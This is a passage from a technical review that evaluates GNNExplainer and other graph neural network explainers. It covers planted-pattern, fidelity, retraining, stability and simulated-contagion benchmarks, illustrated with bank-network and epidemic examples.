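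That result could be due to the GIN, which may have used only part of the grid, or to GNNExplainer itself. Longa and colleagues point out that a single square would be enough for the GIN, because the base graphs contain none. But another explainer, RG-Explainer, scored 0.97 on the same GIN, which suggests that much of the problem was with GNNExplainer. RG-Explainer had an advantage, though, because it favours compact subgraphs and a grid is compact. Longa and colleagues also suspect that GIN is generally hard to explain because researchers developed most explainers on GCNs.

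The Stars dataset shows more directly that a planted answer can be wrong. Each graph has one, two, or at least three star-shaped patterns attached to a random graph, and the GNN has to tell these three classes apart. Longa and colleagues gave the trained GNNs only the stars. Every model always predicted the class with at least three stars, even when given a single star. An explainer that returned exactly the planted stars would have had perfect plausibility, but for graphs with one or two stars its explanations would not have reproduced the prediction.

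Another problem, which they call laziness, is that a GNN can separate two classes by recognizing only one and treating the other as the default. In the Grid-House dataset, one class has both a grid and a house, and the other has only one of the two. Explanations for the class with both could match the planted pattern and have high fidelity. For the other class, explanations that matched the planted pattern usually had low fidelity, and those with high fidelity usually missed the pattern.

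In House-Color, the two classes differ only in whether one house is entirely blue or entirely green, so neither is an obvious default. Even there, no combination of GNN and explainer did well on both classes.

A model of bank distress could easily detect only signs of trouble and rate a bank as sound by default when it finds none. GNNExplainer would still return a subgraph for a bank rated sound, and a supervisor might read it as the set of links that keep the bank safe. Longa and colleagues call explanations for a default class useless and potentially misleading.

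### Real molecules with known patterns

Artificial graphs are simpler than most real ones, so *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) uses 50,000 real molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds. It defines seven tasks whose answers follow from each molecule's structure. Three are to find particular atoms, such as boron. The other four are to find indole (a structure of two joined rings), find patterns known to cause false alarms in drug screening, check for more than four rings, and check for rings of more than six atoms.

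The benchmark also tests what an explainer does when the pattern is absent. If a molecule has no boron, no part of it is special evidence for the answer "no boron". The explainer passes if a standard statistical rule finds no outliers among its scores. When the pattern is present, Proszewska and colleagues score the explainer by ROC AUC.

They focus on the GIN, whose F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) ranged from about 93% to nearly 100%. The table gives averages for edge explanations on the four tasks where edges matter.

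| Explainer | Nothing to find: share with no outliers | Pattern present: ROC AUC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| GraphMask | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| PGExplainer | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

GNNExplainer had the highest average score of the nine explainers tested on edges, but only because it was better at not marking edges in molecules without a pattern. In molecules with a pattern, it ranked the right edges barely better than chance. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that ignores negative signals, was the best at finding the right edges.

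GNNExplainer also did poorly in absolute terms on molecules with nothing to find. In about 43% of cases, it gave some edges scores that stood out. If it made a similar error on a bank network, it would single out some loans when no loan mattered more than any other.

Node explanations were better. GNNExplainer scored 0.69 when there was no pattern to find and 0.54 when there was one. Saliency, the gradient of the prediction with respect to each node's features, scored 0.52 and 0.82. Proszewska and colleagues suggest that explainers struggle because message passing spreads information to neighbouring atoms, which makes its source hard to locate.

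The benchmark measures plausibility. The GIN's high accuracy makes it more likely that the model used the intended patterns, but Proszewska and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee this. A poor score could therefore come from the explainer or from a GNN that learned different chemical patterns. In the more complex tasks, more accurate GNNs tended to have better explanations, which fits the second possibility. For simple tasks such as finding a boron atom, there are few other patterns that would make a GNN almost always right.

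### Hubs, pathways and cascades

A test by Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, comes closer to the language of contagion. They study networks of interacting proteins and first planted four kinds of signal in small artificial graphs:

- a "needle", where one node determines the label;
- a "hub", made up of a central node and its neighbours;
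- a "pathway" of five connected nodes that are active together;
- a "cascade" of five nodes whose activity rises along a chain.

The GNNs classified all the test graphs correctly. Higgins and colleagues then measured how much of each explainer's total score went to the planted nodes. They compared GNNExplainer with saliency, LRP and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients while the features change from a neutral baseline to their real values.

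| Planted signal | GNNExplainer | Saliency | Integrated gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Pathway | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Cascade | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The graphs with pathways and cascades have 12 nodes, five of them planted, so an explainer that gave every node the same score would get 0.42. GNNExplainer did only slightly better. Its top-ranked node was always a planted one, so it found part of the pathway every time. Higgins and colleagues conclude that GNNExplainer is better at finding a subset that preserves the prediction than at recovering the full pathway, as we would expect from its objective.

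The measure may also put GNNExplainer at a disadvantage. Higgins and colleagues ran its search for 100 steps, which at the default learning rate keeps the weights roughly between 0.27 and 0.73. Even if all five planted nodes had the highest weight in that range and the other seven had the lowest, the planted nodes would have only 66% of the total, a limit that gradient methods do not have. The study also used masks on nodes, so it did not test the edge masks that an analyst would use to trace a route.

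In the cascade test, Higgins and colleagues set the activity of all five nodes at once and based the label on a weighted sum, so nothing spreads between nodes, despite the test's name. A model could predict the label correctly from the node features without using any edges. If an explainer finds all five nodes, it has located the signal, but this doesn't show that one node activated the next.

They then trained a GNN to detect breast cancer from gene activity in 1,222 samples, using a network of known protein associations. The GNN had a balanced accuracy of 89.7%. This time, the expected answer was the neighbourhoods of four genes well known in breast cancer research. Integrated gradients scored these neighbourhoods 4 to 11 times as highly as the rest of the network, while GNNExplainer scored them less than 0.3 times as highly. GNNExplainer's scores also increased with distance from the known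 genes. For BRCA1, they rose from 0.005 for direct neighbours to 0.066 for proteins four steps away.

This part of the study measures only plausibility. The four genes matter in cancer, but the GNN may have used other genes to tell the samples apart, in which case a faithful explainer should not favour these four. Higgins and colleagues also ranked every protein by a score that rises when values are high close to the protein and low further away. The cancer gene TP53 ranked only in the 22nd percentile with GNNExplainer, compared with the 99th with integrated gradients. But Higgins and colleagues designed the score after seeing this pattern around the same four genes, mainly in the results of integrated gradients and LRP, so it was likely to favour those methods.

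Integrated gradients also tended to give higher ranks to proteins with more connections (rank correlation 0.72). Many important disease genes are highly connected, so this bias can look like biological insight. In a network of banks, an explainer with the same bias would often highlight the large banks that supervisors already worry about, whether or not the model relied on them.

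## Tests that remove or keep parts of the graph

Real data, such as a network of banks, has no planted pattern that defines which edges an explainer should return. Researchers can still test faithfulness by editing the graph and running the trained GNN again. If an explanation contains what the model relied on, the prediction should change when the explanation is removed from the graph and stay the same when only the explanation is kept.

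### Fidelity

Most such tests use two measures, fidelity plus and fidelity minus. For a graph $G$, an explanation $G_S$ and the label $\hat{y}$ that the GNN predicts from the full graph, they are

$$\mathrm{Fid}^+ = \left|P_\Phi(\hat{y} \mid G) - P_\Phi(\hat{y} \mid G \setminus G_S)\right|, \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^- = \left|P_\Phi(\hat{y} \mid G) - P_\Phi(\hat{y} \mid G_S)\right|$$

where $G \setminus G_S$ is the graph without the explanation. Fid⁺ tests necessity and should be high. Fid⁻ tests sufficiency and should be low. Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, combine the two in a characterization score, which is a weighted harmonic mean:

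$$\mathrm{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\mathrm{Fid}^+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1-\mathrm{Fid}^-}}$$

A harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so an explanation has to pass both tests to score well. The table applies the measures, with equal weights, to the bank with loans to two troubled banks (A and B) and funding from a sound one (C). From the full graph, the model puts the bank's probability of distress at 0.924.

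| Explanation | Fid⁺ | Fid⁻ | Characterization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| A and B | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| A, B and C | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| C alone | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.08 |

A single loan does almost as well as both loans on sufficiency but much worse on necessity, which brings down its combined score.

The results depend on details that differ between papers. Amara and colleagues compare predicted labels instead of probabilities. Loan A then scores 0, because the model still predicts distress without it. The two loans together score 1, as do all three edges together, so the smaller explanation no longer scores higher.

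The absolute values don't show whether a change raised or lowered the probability of distress. Removing C raises it by 0.05, yet C gets a positive Fid⁺, as if it supported the prediction. Keeping only A and B also raises the probability, and the increase counts as an error in Fid⁻.

Papers also use the names of these metrics inconsistently. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, give "sufficiency" as another name for fidelity plus, whereas Amara and colleagues use fidelity plus to measure necessity. Amara and colleagues also report 1 − Fid⁻, so that higher is better. Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *GNNX-BENCH*, define sufficiency as the share of predictions that stay the same. They want it high for ordinary explanations but low for counterfactual ones, which are supposed to change the prediction. Before comparing scores from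 two papers, a reader has to check each formula and whether higher or lower is better.

### The problem of unfamiliar graphs

The main objection to fidelity is that a cut-down graph may be unlike anything in the GNN's training data. Suppose every bank in the training data had at least 20 counterparties. An explanation with five edges leaves a bank with at most five, and the GNN was never trained on such a bank. If the predicted probability falls, the explanation may have left out important evidence, or the GNN's predictions may be unreliable for banks with so few counterparties.

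The same problem can make a bad explanation look good. Removing many irrelevant edges could change the prediction because the remaining graph is so sparse, and those edges would then have a high Fid⁺. Setting features to zero can create equally odd inputs, such as a bank with no capital, no liquid assets and no profits.

Few papers account for the difference between edited graphs and training data. Proszewska and Siddharth list the tests in 20 papers on GNN explanations, including their own. By their count, 17 measured sufficiency, and 14 of those did not account for this difference.

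#### Milder edits

One response is to make smaller changes to the graph. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) describes robust fidelity, which tests necessity by deleting random subsets of the explanation's edges, rather than all of them, and averaging the results. It tests sufficiency in the same way, using the edges outside the explanation.

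Deleting the explanation's edges at random, instead of always removing them all, keeps the edited graphs closer to the originals but weakens the test. Suppose we delete each edge of the explanation "A and B" with a probability of 0.3. Both loans remain in 49% of cases, one remains in 42%, and both disappear in only 9%. The predicted probability changes by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.74 when we always remove both. Because either loan is enough to support the prediction, most of the milder edits don't change the label. The result also depends on the deletion probability, and random deletion can still produce an implausible graph, such as one where a bank makes loans but has no funding.

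#### Training a new model

Another response is to train on the edited graphs so that they fall within the training distribution. Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024) adapted this idea from image recognition in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*.

1. Explain the GNN's prediction for every graph in the training data.
2. Keep only the highest-ranked edges of each graph, for example the top 10%, and drop any node that has no edges left.
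3. Train a new GNN from a random start on these smaller graphs.
4. Measure its accuracy on complete test graphs.
5. Repeat with different percentages, and then with the lowest-ranked edges instead of the highest.

Dropping isolated nodes matters because their features can be enough for an accurate prediction. On datasets of molecules and enzymes, Rezaei and colleagues got high accuracy with almost no edges until they removed these nodes. In a bank network, a new model could predict distress from the banks' accounts alone, which would make almost any choice of edges look good.

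Rezaei and colleagues test on full graphs partly because cutting edges can create new patterns that reveal the class. But the training and test graphs then differ again, so they draw conclusions only from high accuracy. If a GNN trained on the top edges does well, those edges are predictive. If a GNN trained on the bottom edges does well, the explainer has missed predictive edges. Low accuracy is inconclusive, since it could come from the difference between training and test graphs or from poor training.

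Rezaei and colleagues tested four explainers and random edge scores on five datasets with two types of GNN. In most settings, GNNExplainer did about as well as random scores. PGExplainer did well with a GCN when the graphs contained one of two motifs, but no better than random when a third motif was possible. Rezaei and colleagues therefore recommend using retraining to compare explainers for a specific model, dataset and explanation size, but not to rank explainers in general.

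This is serious evidence against GNNExplainer, but retraining doesn't test faithfulness directly, because it measures whether edges contain useful information rather than whether the original model used them. Suppose a GNN relied only on loan A, and loan B carried the same information. An explainer that returned B would pass, because a new GNN could learn from B. The study also covers only predictions about whole graphs, so its results may not apply to predictions about individual banks.

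Kosan and colleagues also retrained GNNs, both on the explanations alone and on the graphs left after removing them. Training on the explanations did not fully recover the original accuracy, while training on the remaining graphs often did. The data apparently contained a lot of redundant evidence, so an edge can be part of a good explanation even when the rest of the graph would support the same prediction.

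In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) instead use retraining to measure whether an explanation helps a GNN generalize. They train a GNN with a penalty for relying on nodes outside the explanation, then test it on graphs that differ from the training data, such as heavier molecules. The explainer's score is the percentage improvement over a GNN trained without the penalty. If accuracy rises from 70% to 77%, for instance, the score is 10%.

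The idea is that causes should remain predictive when conditions change, while coincidences often do not. Zhang and colleagues argue that fidelity cannot distinguish the two, because an explanation can match the model's behaviour closely without reflecting how the data came about. But their score doesn't measure faithfulness either. An explainer that accurately reported a GNN's reliance on a coincidence would probably score poorly.

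### Why faithfulness scores are not interchangeable

Azzolin and colleagues show that all these measures of sufficiency and necessity take the same form: each averages how much the model's output moves under certain changes to the graph. The measures differ in which changes they allow and how they calculate the difference in output. Azzolin and colleagues also prove that, for some models and graphs, switching to another set of changes can move an explanation's score across its whole possible range.

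This can happen in the earlier variant of the three-edge example, where funding from the sound bank lowers the distress score by 3. Keeping only loan A leaves the label unchanged, but deleting only loan B reverses it. Loan A is a sufficient explanation under the first test but not under the second, even though the second keeps more of the graph.

Azzolin and colleagues also compared three self-explaining GNNs on artificial graphs. One test either replaced the part outside the explanation with the corresponding part of another graph or removed random edges from it. The other test only removed a fixed number of random edges. The table gives the sufficiency scores, where higher is better.

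| Model | Familiar graphs, replacement or removal | Familiar graphs, removal only | Shifted graphs, replacement or removal | Shifted graphs, removal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 | 82 | 83 | 88 |
| GSAT | 78 | 84 | 76 | 79 |
| CIGA | 65 | 73 | 85 | 86 |

The top-ranked model changes with the test on both familiar and shifted graphs. Some gaps between models are smaller than the variation between training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than these rankings. The danger is that a company can choose a test that makes its explanations look good. Azzolin and colleagues give banks as an example and argue that anyone who certifies explanations as faithful should disclose exactly how they measured faithfulness.

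#### Irrelevant edges

Common necessity measures also don't penalize explanations for including irrelevant edges. If the bank with three links had eight more loans that didn't affect the model's score, removing A and B would lower the probability of distress by 0.74, and so would removing A, B and all eight irrelevant loans. Both explanations would therefore have the same Fid⁺. Robust fidelity has this problem too, because it deletes each edge with the same probability however many edges the explanation contains.

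Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation, based on the dataset's average graph size. If we delete one edge at random from "A and B", the probability always falls by 0.30. Deleting one from the ten-loan explanation usually removes an irrelevant loan, so the average drop is only 0.06. In a test on GSAT, the new measure fell from 54 to 34 when the explanation grew from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, while robust fidelity rose slightly, from 18 to 21.

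#### Ordinary and self-explaining GNNs

For many ordinary GNNs, a perfectly faithful explanation is useless because it doesn't narrow down which edges matter. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the model's output and every change inside it does. They prove that for an injective GNN, which gives different representations to different neighbourhoods, the only strictly faithful explanation of a node's prediction is the node's entire computation graph. Every edge in that graph affects the output at least slightly, so leaving one out breaks the first condition.

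In the three-edge example, the strictly faithful explanation is A, B and C. In a dense bank network, it could include most of the system. It would also be the same for every injective GNN with the same number of layers, so it would not show a supervisor what a particular model had learned. A useful explanation of an ordinary GNN has to leave out some edges with small effects, and someone has to decide which effects are small enough to ignore.

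Self-explaining GNNs can avoid this trade-off in principle, because their classifier makes its prediction from the selected subgraph. In practice, Azzolin and colleagues found that popular designs let in information from the rest of the graph. They identify four ways to reduce this:

- give the classifier the original node features instead of the extractor's processed ones, which already contain information from neighbours;
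- give dropped edges a weight of exactly zero;
- calculate the final prediction only from nodes in the explanation;
- prevent message passing between distant nodes.

These changes helped only some of the time. Restricting the final calculation to the explanation improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases. Using weights of exactly zero raised the faithfulness of one model, RAGE, from 33 to 46 on a set of artificial graphs. But on another set, the same change cut GSAT's accuracy from 92% to 53%, probably because exact zeros make training difficult. A supervisor who replaces an ordinary GNN with a self-explaining one would still need to test whether its predictions depend on edges that its explanations leave out.

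This also affects GNNs designed to ignore changing conditions, such as one meant to pick out the links that cause distress in both calm periods and crises. Azzolin and colleagues prove that even if such a model selects exactly the right links, its predictions can change with conditions unless the selected subgraph is strictly sufficient.

### How GNNExplainer compares with other methods

GNNExplainer had mixed but often good results in the first large benchmarks. Amara and colleagues tested explainers on ten real datasets, limiting each explanation to ten edges. Most methods found sufficient explanations, but few found necessary ones. Saliency had the best combined score. Occlusion, which removes one edge at a time and measures the effect, came first in one of the four settings but was about 10,000 times slower.

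Only saliency, occlusion and a simple baseline had a Fid⁺ above 0.6 in any of the settings. The baseline scores edges higher the closer they are to the predicted node, without using the model. In a bank network, it would return the direct counterparties of the bank being predicted. An explanation could therefore do well on necessity without revealing anything about how the model works, so it makes sense to compare explainers with baselines like this one.

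GNNExplainer did much better on eBay data, where the GNN had to detect fraud in a network with 208,000 transactions, 1.48% of them fraudulent. It was clearly the best method for explaining frauds the GNN had correctly identified, and its explanations were sufficient and necessary. Amara and colleagues attribute this to its separate masks for edges and features, since both carried useful information. Like bank failures, these frauds are rare events in a large financial network, but the test excluded frauds the GNN had missed and legitimate transactions it had flagged. On five other datasets, most explainers did worse when the GNN's prediction was wrong.

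For finding sufficient explanations, Kosan and colleagues recommended GNNExplainer and RCExplainer, which looks for robust sets of important edges. They noted that GNNExplainer's loss function directly rewards sufficiency, so a sufficiency test favors it. They found that no method was best on every dataset and that explanations generally did poorly on necessity.

#### Removing edges in order

*Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, compares each explainer with chance using a score called edge pertinence.

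1. Rank the edges in the computation graph by the explainer's scores.
2. Remove them in that order until the prediction changes, up to a maximum of 100 edges, and record the model's output after each removal.
3. Remove the same number of edges in a random order and record the output again.
4. Calculate the share of steps at which the explainer's order had reduced the output more than the random order.
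5. Repeat with other random orders and take the average.

A score of 1 means the explainer's order was always better than the random ones, and chance would give about 0.5. Both orders remove the same number of edges, which partly addresses the problem of unfamiliar graphs. However, a random order may remove edges from all over the graph, while an explainer removes them mostly around one node, so the edited graphs can still be unfamiliar in different ways.

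The table shows results for predicting a node's class, averaged over three datasets and two types of GNN. Feature pertinence uses a similar test that replaces features with values from nodes in other classes. Input × gradient multiplies each input by its gradient.

| Explainer | Edge pertinence | Feature pertinence |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Input × gradient | 0.86 | 0.94 |
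| LRP | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.52 |

GNNExplainer's edge ranking was only slightly better than chance, but its feature ranking was almost as good as the best. When the task was to predict a number instead of a class, its edge pertinence was 0.48, compared with 1.00 for integrated gradients. None of the five datasets is a bank network, although some of the researchers work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

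Even a good ranking can score near 0.5, because the method counts ties as failures. In the original three-edge example, the best possible ranking puts A first, B second and C last, and it scores exactly 0.5 when compared with all six possible orders. It wins at both steps against the orders that start with C. But removing B first has the same effect as removing A first, so at the first step it ties with the orders that start with A or B and gets no credit. If ties counted as half a success, it would score 0.75. But the rule is the same for every explainer, so ties alone probably don't account for the gap between 0.54 and 0.87.

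A likely reason GNNExplainer does worse is that it optimizes something different from what the test measures. It looks for edges that preserve the prediction when they are kept, while pertinence measures the effect of removing edges one after another. GNNExplainer also tends to give similar weights to all edges that help the prediction, even if some have much larger effects. Nerini and colleagues instead suggest that it does worse because it has no access to the inside of the model, but this can't be the whole explanation, since GNNExplainer also uses the model's gradients to adjust its mask.

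This may also help explain why the benchmarks disagree. GNNExplainer does best in tests that reward sufficiency or let it use node features, as in the eBay study. It does worst in tests that depend on its ranking of edges, which is what matters for tracing contagion.

### Stability

An explainer can also give different explanations of the same prediction. Kosan and colleagues ran GNNExplainer three times on the same trained GNNs, changing only the random start, and kept the ten highest-scoring edges each time. They measured the overlap between two explanations by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges in both explanations divided by the number in at least one. The table shows the approximate results for GNNExplainer, from which we can calculate the number of shared edges.

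| Dataset | Jaccard similarity | Shared edges out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB-B (film collaborations) | 0.18 | 3 |
| Proteins | 0.28 | 4 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 0.44 | 6 |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 0.47 | 6 |
| Mutag (molecules) | 0.57 | 7 |
| AIDS (molecules) | 0.80 | 9 |

The high similarity on AIDS is limited evidence of stability, because its graphs have only about 16 edges on average and two random choices of ten edges would share about six. Overlap was lowest on IMDB-B, whose graphs have about 97 edges on average. Bank networks can be even larger and denser. RCExplainer was much more stable, with similarities between 0.70 and 0.97.

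GNNExplainer selected different edges, but their sufficiency stayed about the same. Kosan and colleagues conclude that many predictions have several equally good explanations, so any single one is incomplete. We would expect this if two loans each supported a prediction of distress.

Nerini and colleagues report a much more reassuring stability of 0.96 for GNNExplainer's edge scores in node classification. But they compare the full lists of scores, not the top edges:

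$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{\lVert \hat{s}_1 - \hat{s}_2 \rVert}{2}$$

where $\hat{s}_1$ and $\hat{s}_2$ are the scores from two runs, each scaled to a length of 1. This measure can be high even if the rankings are unrelated. Suppose every edge gets a weight of 0.5 plus or minus some random noise, typically about 0.03. Two runs would have a stability of about 0.96, but their ten highest-scoring edges would be different random selections. Someone who plans to use only the top edges should measure the overlap between them.

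#### Changes to the graph and the model

Small errors in the data can also change an explanation. When Kosan and colleagues added random edges to the graphs, explanations became less similar to the originals, especially on the dense IMDB-B graphs. GNNExplainer was less stable than methods such as PGExplainer, which learn from many graphs. This instability is a concern for interbank data, where some exposures may be missing or estimated.

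Tai and colleagues trace part of the instability in self-explaining GNNs to the influence of neighbouring edges. When they reran a model on its own explanation, an edge's score tended to change more if its neighbours' scores had changed. With a strong penalty on explanation size, even edges in the planted pattern became sensitive to their surroundings. Asking for a very small subgraph may therefore make the explanation less reliable.

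Explanations of two types of GNN may differ because the models rely on different evidence. With GNNExplainer, an analyst could easily mistake random variation for a difference between the models, because explanations of a GCN and of other types of GNN had similarities between 0.17 and 0.80, almost the same range as repeated explanations of one model.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, found similar problems with GNNExplainer's feature scores. They trained three types of GNN to distinguish random graphs whose links are spread fairly evenly from those in which a few nodes have most of the links. Each node had four features, including its number of connections and its neighbours' average number of connections. All the models were perfectly accurate, but each feature's importance score varied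 with the number of layers, the size of the internal representations and the random seed.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov expected the number of connections to matter most, because it is the main theoretical difference between the two kinds of graph, but it often didn't. That result alone is weak evidence against GNNExplainer, since a model could have used another feature to separate the graphs. The variation with the seed is more worrying, but each new seed also produced a new model. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have relied on different features, GNNExplainer may have been unstable, or both. The study doesn't test edge masks.

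### Acting on one highlighted edge

Suppose a supervisor runs GNNExplainer once, sees loan A highlighted and considers limiting it. If another loan, B, is interchangeable with A to the model, repeated runs can reveal this. If each run were equally likely to highlight A or B, five runs would all highlight the same loan only about 6% of the time, so five identical results would be fairly good evidence that the two loans are not equally likely to be highlighted.

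Repeated runs don't show whether the selected edge is right. Gradient methods such as integrated gradients return the same scores every time (a stability of 1.00), even if those scores misrepresent the model. Averaging several GNNExplainer runs can also mislead. If half the runs select loan A and half select loan B, the average gives both loans a moderate weight, which looks the same as if the model needed both.

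To tell these cases apart, the supervisor can remove each loan from the graph alone, then both together, and run the GNN each time. If the prediction requires both loans, removing either one will reverse it. If either loan is enough, as in the original example, only removing both will reverse it. In that case, limiting just the highlighted loan would leave the model's prediction of distress unchanged.

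## Tests on simulated contagion with known transmission chains

Researchers who simulate an outbreak know how the infection spreads, so they can check whether an explanation contains the route it took. Published simulations range from a single step of infection to outbreaks with timed contacts among 500 people.

### One step of infection

Baldassarre and Azizpour used the simplest kind of simulated contagion, in which a sick person infects every neighbour except those who are immune or connected only virtually. They trained a one-layer GNN on 100,000 random networks of up to 30 people to predict who would be sick one step later. The correct explanation of a new infection is a sick neighbour and the physical contact between them and the newly infected person.

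On individual cases, they compared LRP with guided backpropagation and with sensitivity analysis, which squares the gradient of the prediction with respect to each feature.

In one case, person 1 infected person 2. Sensitivity analysis put a lot of weight on person 2's own health. This accurately reflects the model, which would predict illness even more strongly if person 2 had been sick at the start, but it doesn't help find the source. Guided backpropagation identified person 1 as the source but gave the contact between them very little importance, while LRP identified both person 1 and the contact.

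Guided backpropagation can also suggest a transmission that never happened. When Baldassarre and Azizpour used it to explain why an immune person stayed healthy, it highlighted one of that person's sick neighbours. Immunity lowers the score for infection, so a method that drops negative gradients cannot show its effect. LRP instead attributed most of the prediction to the immune person's own features.

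The design of the GNN affected how many sources the methods found. In one case, a healthy person had two sick neighbours. All three methods identified only one of the neighbours when the GNN took the maximum of the incoming messages, but identified both when it added the messages. The shorter explanation may be faithful to the GNN, because a maximum uses only the largest message, but it leaves out a possible source of the infection. However, the GNN that added messages made a wrong prediction for an immune person surrounded by sick neighbours.

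These cases show how explanations can go wrong, but not how often they do. Each case also involves only one step, so they don't test whether an explainer can connect several links into a chain.

### Distance from the nearest infected person

The Infection benchmark from *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* has longer routes. It uses a random network of 1,000 people, 50 of them infected. Links have a direction, and each possible link exists with probability 0.004, which gives each person about four incoming links. The GNN predicts how many steps separate a person from the nearest infected one. Faber and colleagues used four-layer GNNs and repeated the experiment ten times.

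The same 50 people stay infected throughout the benchmark, and the label only measures distance from the nearest infected person, so the benchmark does not simulate contagion despite its name. For someone two steps away, the correct explanation is the two-link route from the nearest infected person. In a real outbreak, that person might have caught the disease by a longer route from someone else. An explainer that does well on this benchmark has found what determines the label, which may differ from the route an infection would take.

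When a GNN predicts that nobody within two steps of a person is infected, no single route explains the prediction. The prediction depends on everyone within two steps, about 20 people on average, and a single route shows only that the people on it are healthy. Removing one link doesn't change the prediction either, because there is still no infected person nearby. Similarly, if a model rates a bank as safe because none of its direct or indirect borrowers is in trouble, a small subgraph can't show that all of them are sound.

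### GNNExplainer's results

Longa and colleagues simplified the benchmark to three classes and trained five types of two-layer GNN. They defined the correct explanations as follows.

| Person | Correct explanation |
|---|---|
| Already infected | The person alone |
| One or two steps from infection | Any route of one or two links from an infected person |
| Three or more steps away | All routes of up to two links that lead to the person |

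If several routes were correct, the explanation was compared with each and the highest score was kept. GNNExplainer had the best average rank for both plausibility and fidelity, although Grad-CAM had the highest single scores.

These ranks are weak evidence that GNNExplainer can trace an infection, because they are based only on the class that each explainer explained best. That class could be people who are already infected, whose correct explanation contains no route. With a GCN, for example, Grad-CAM's plausibility was 1.00 for infected people but 0.81 for people one or two steps away. With the other four types of GNN, its scores for people one or two steps away were between 0.58 and 0.67.

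The scores also measure whether an explainer highlights the right people rather than the right links, because Longa and colleagues converted edge weights into node weights by averaging over each person's links. This can lower an explainer's score even when it finds the right link. Suppose someone on the true route has eight links, and GNNExplainer gives the correct one a weight of 1 and the others 0. That person's node weight is 0.125, which is lower than that of someone off the route whose only link has a weight of 0.2.

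GNNExplainer's rank is also based on only some of the GNNs, because Longa and colleagues discarded explanations whose weights were all nearly the same. Its explanations passed this check for all three classes with GraphSAGE, which averages neighbours' messages, and with GAT, which weights neighbours by attention. With a GCN, they passed only for the two classes of uninfected people.

Longa and colleagues also examined individual explanations for people one or two steps from infection, using the most plausible explainer for each GNN. They could see little agreement between what the explainers highlighted and the true infection routes, even though the plausibility scores were relatively high. They found no correlation between plausibility and fidelity on this benchmark either, and suggest that leaving out a single person can break the route the GNN needs. An explanation that gets most of a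 transmission chain right may therefore be of little use.

Explanations for people far from infection were usually poor. Longa and colleagues think most of the GNNs learned to recognize the other two classes and treated this one as the default. The GCN was an exception. Simple gradients on its nodes scored above 0.8 on both plausibility and fidelity for this class, but did badly on the other two.

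### Recovering a whole route

He and colleagues used the benchmark to test two methods that search for the strongest walk through the GNN's layers. Their version sorts people into six classes, from already infected to five or more steps away, and their four-layer GNN classified everyone in the test network correctly. They left out people in the last class, who have no route to find, and people with more than one shortest route.

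The paper's own search recovered 99.07% of the true routes exactly, compared with 91.12% for AMP-ave, the earlier approximation. In one example with a three-link route, AMP-ave chose a wrong step in the GNN's third layer because it approximates by averaging.

This is the best result for path recovery on the benchmark, and it shows that an explanation can reproduce a known route when the model has learned the right rule. But most of the routes were probably short. We can use the numbers of people, links and infections to estimate roughly how far people are from an infected person and how many have only one shortest route.

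| Steps from infection | Share of all people | Share of these with only one shortest route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 90% |
| 2 | 39% | 60% |
| 3 | 31% | 25% |
| 4 | 6% | 15% |

By these estimates, about four in five of the uninfected people in the test were one or two steps from infection. The test therefore includes few long chains, and by design it excludes people with several equally short routes. A single explanation is most likely to mislead someone tracing contagion in those cases.

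He and colleagues compared GNNExplainer's edge mask with the masks from other methods, but did not measure how often it recovers these routes. Their comparison shows how similar the methods are, but not whether any of them found the true route. The 99.07% is a result for walk search, so it is not evidence that GNNExplainer can identify transmission paths.

### Timed contacts

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) simulated something much closer to an outbreak. Their population has 500 people, five of them infected at the start, and nobody recovers. Twenty contacts take place at each time step. When a sick person meets a healthy one, the disease spreads with a probability of 0.1 if both wear masks and 0.9 otherwise.

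The order of contacts matters here, unlike in the Infection benchmark. If L meets M before catching the disease from K, L cannot pass it on to M at that meeting. A static network with the same links would show a route from K through L to M that the infection could not have taken.

Chance also affects transmission, so the same contacts can lead to different outbreaks. Xiong and colleagues simulated the spread 1,000 times and counted a chain of contacts as correct if its probability was above 5%. They estimated that even a perfect model could predict who would fall ill with only about 84% accuracy. Their two models reached 81.6% and 80.7%, close to that limit.

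#### The model's memory

The models are event-based temporal GNNs, which process contacts in the order they happen. For each person, the model stores a list of numbers called a memory. After each contact, it calculates a message for each of the two people from both memories and the features of the contact, such as its time and whether the people wore masks. It then uses each message to update that person's memory.

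After the last contact, an embedding stage turns the memories into final representations, and a decoder predicts who is infected. The embedding stage combines each person's memory with those of their neighbours in the more accurate model, but only copies the memory in the other.

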